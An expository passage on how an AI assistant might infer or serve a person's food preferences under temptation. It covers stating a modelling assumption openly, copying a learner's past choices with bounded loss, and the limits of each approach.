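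The designer could instead have the assistant state the assumption. It might tell Ana, "I assume that temptation never adds more than 1 point to cake, so I think you prefer it." Few people could judge a number like that, but she could judge what it implies, for example that she would still usually choose cake a week ahead. Stating the assumption gives her something specific to dispute, though it doesn't make the assumption true. It also lets the designer show her how the advice would change if the limit were 3.

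An assistant can also help without inferring a reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that an assistant that copies the last action of a person who is learning to choose well can do nearly as well as that person. If each choice is worth between 0 and 1, the assistant's total loss is at most one point more than the learner's. When there are several kinds of situation, the assistant copies the learner's last action in the same kind of situation and loses at most one extra point for each kind. Copying requires no estimate of β or theory of bias.

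But a copier can't correct a lasting mistake. If Ana gives in to temptation for years, it will keep serving her cake. It also has nothing to copy when she faces a new menu.

Letting her choose avoids imposing a guess about her preference, and she may also value deciding for herself, which the table leaves out. But the assistant still has to decide what to put in the fridge. Stocking both dishes suits a cake-lover, but a salad-lover who is tempted by cake has to resist it every evening.
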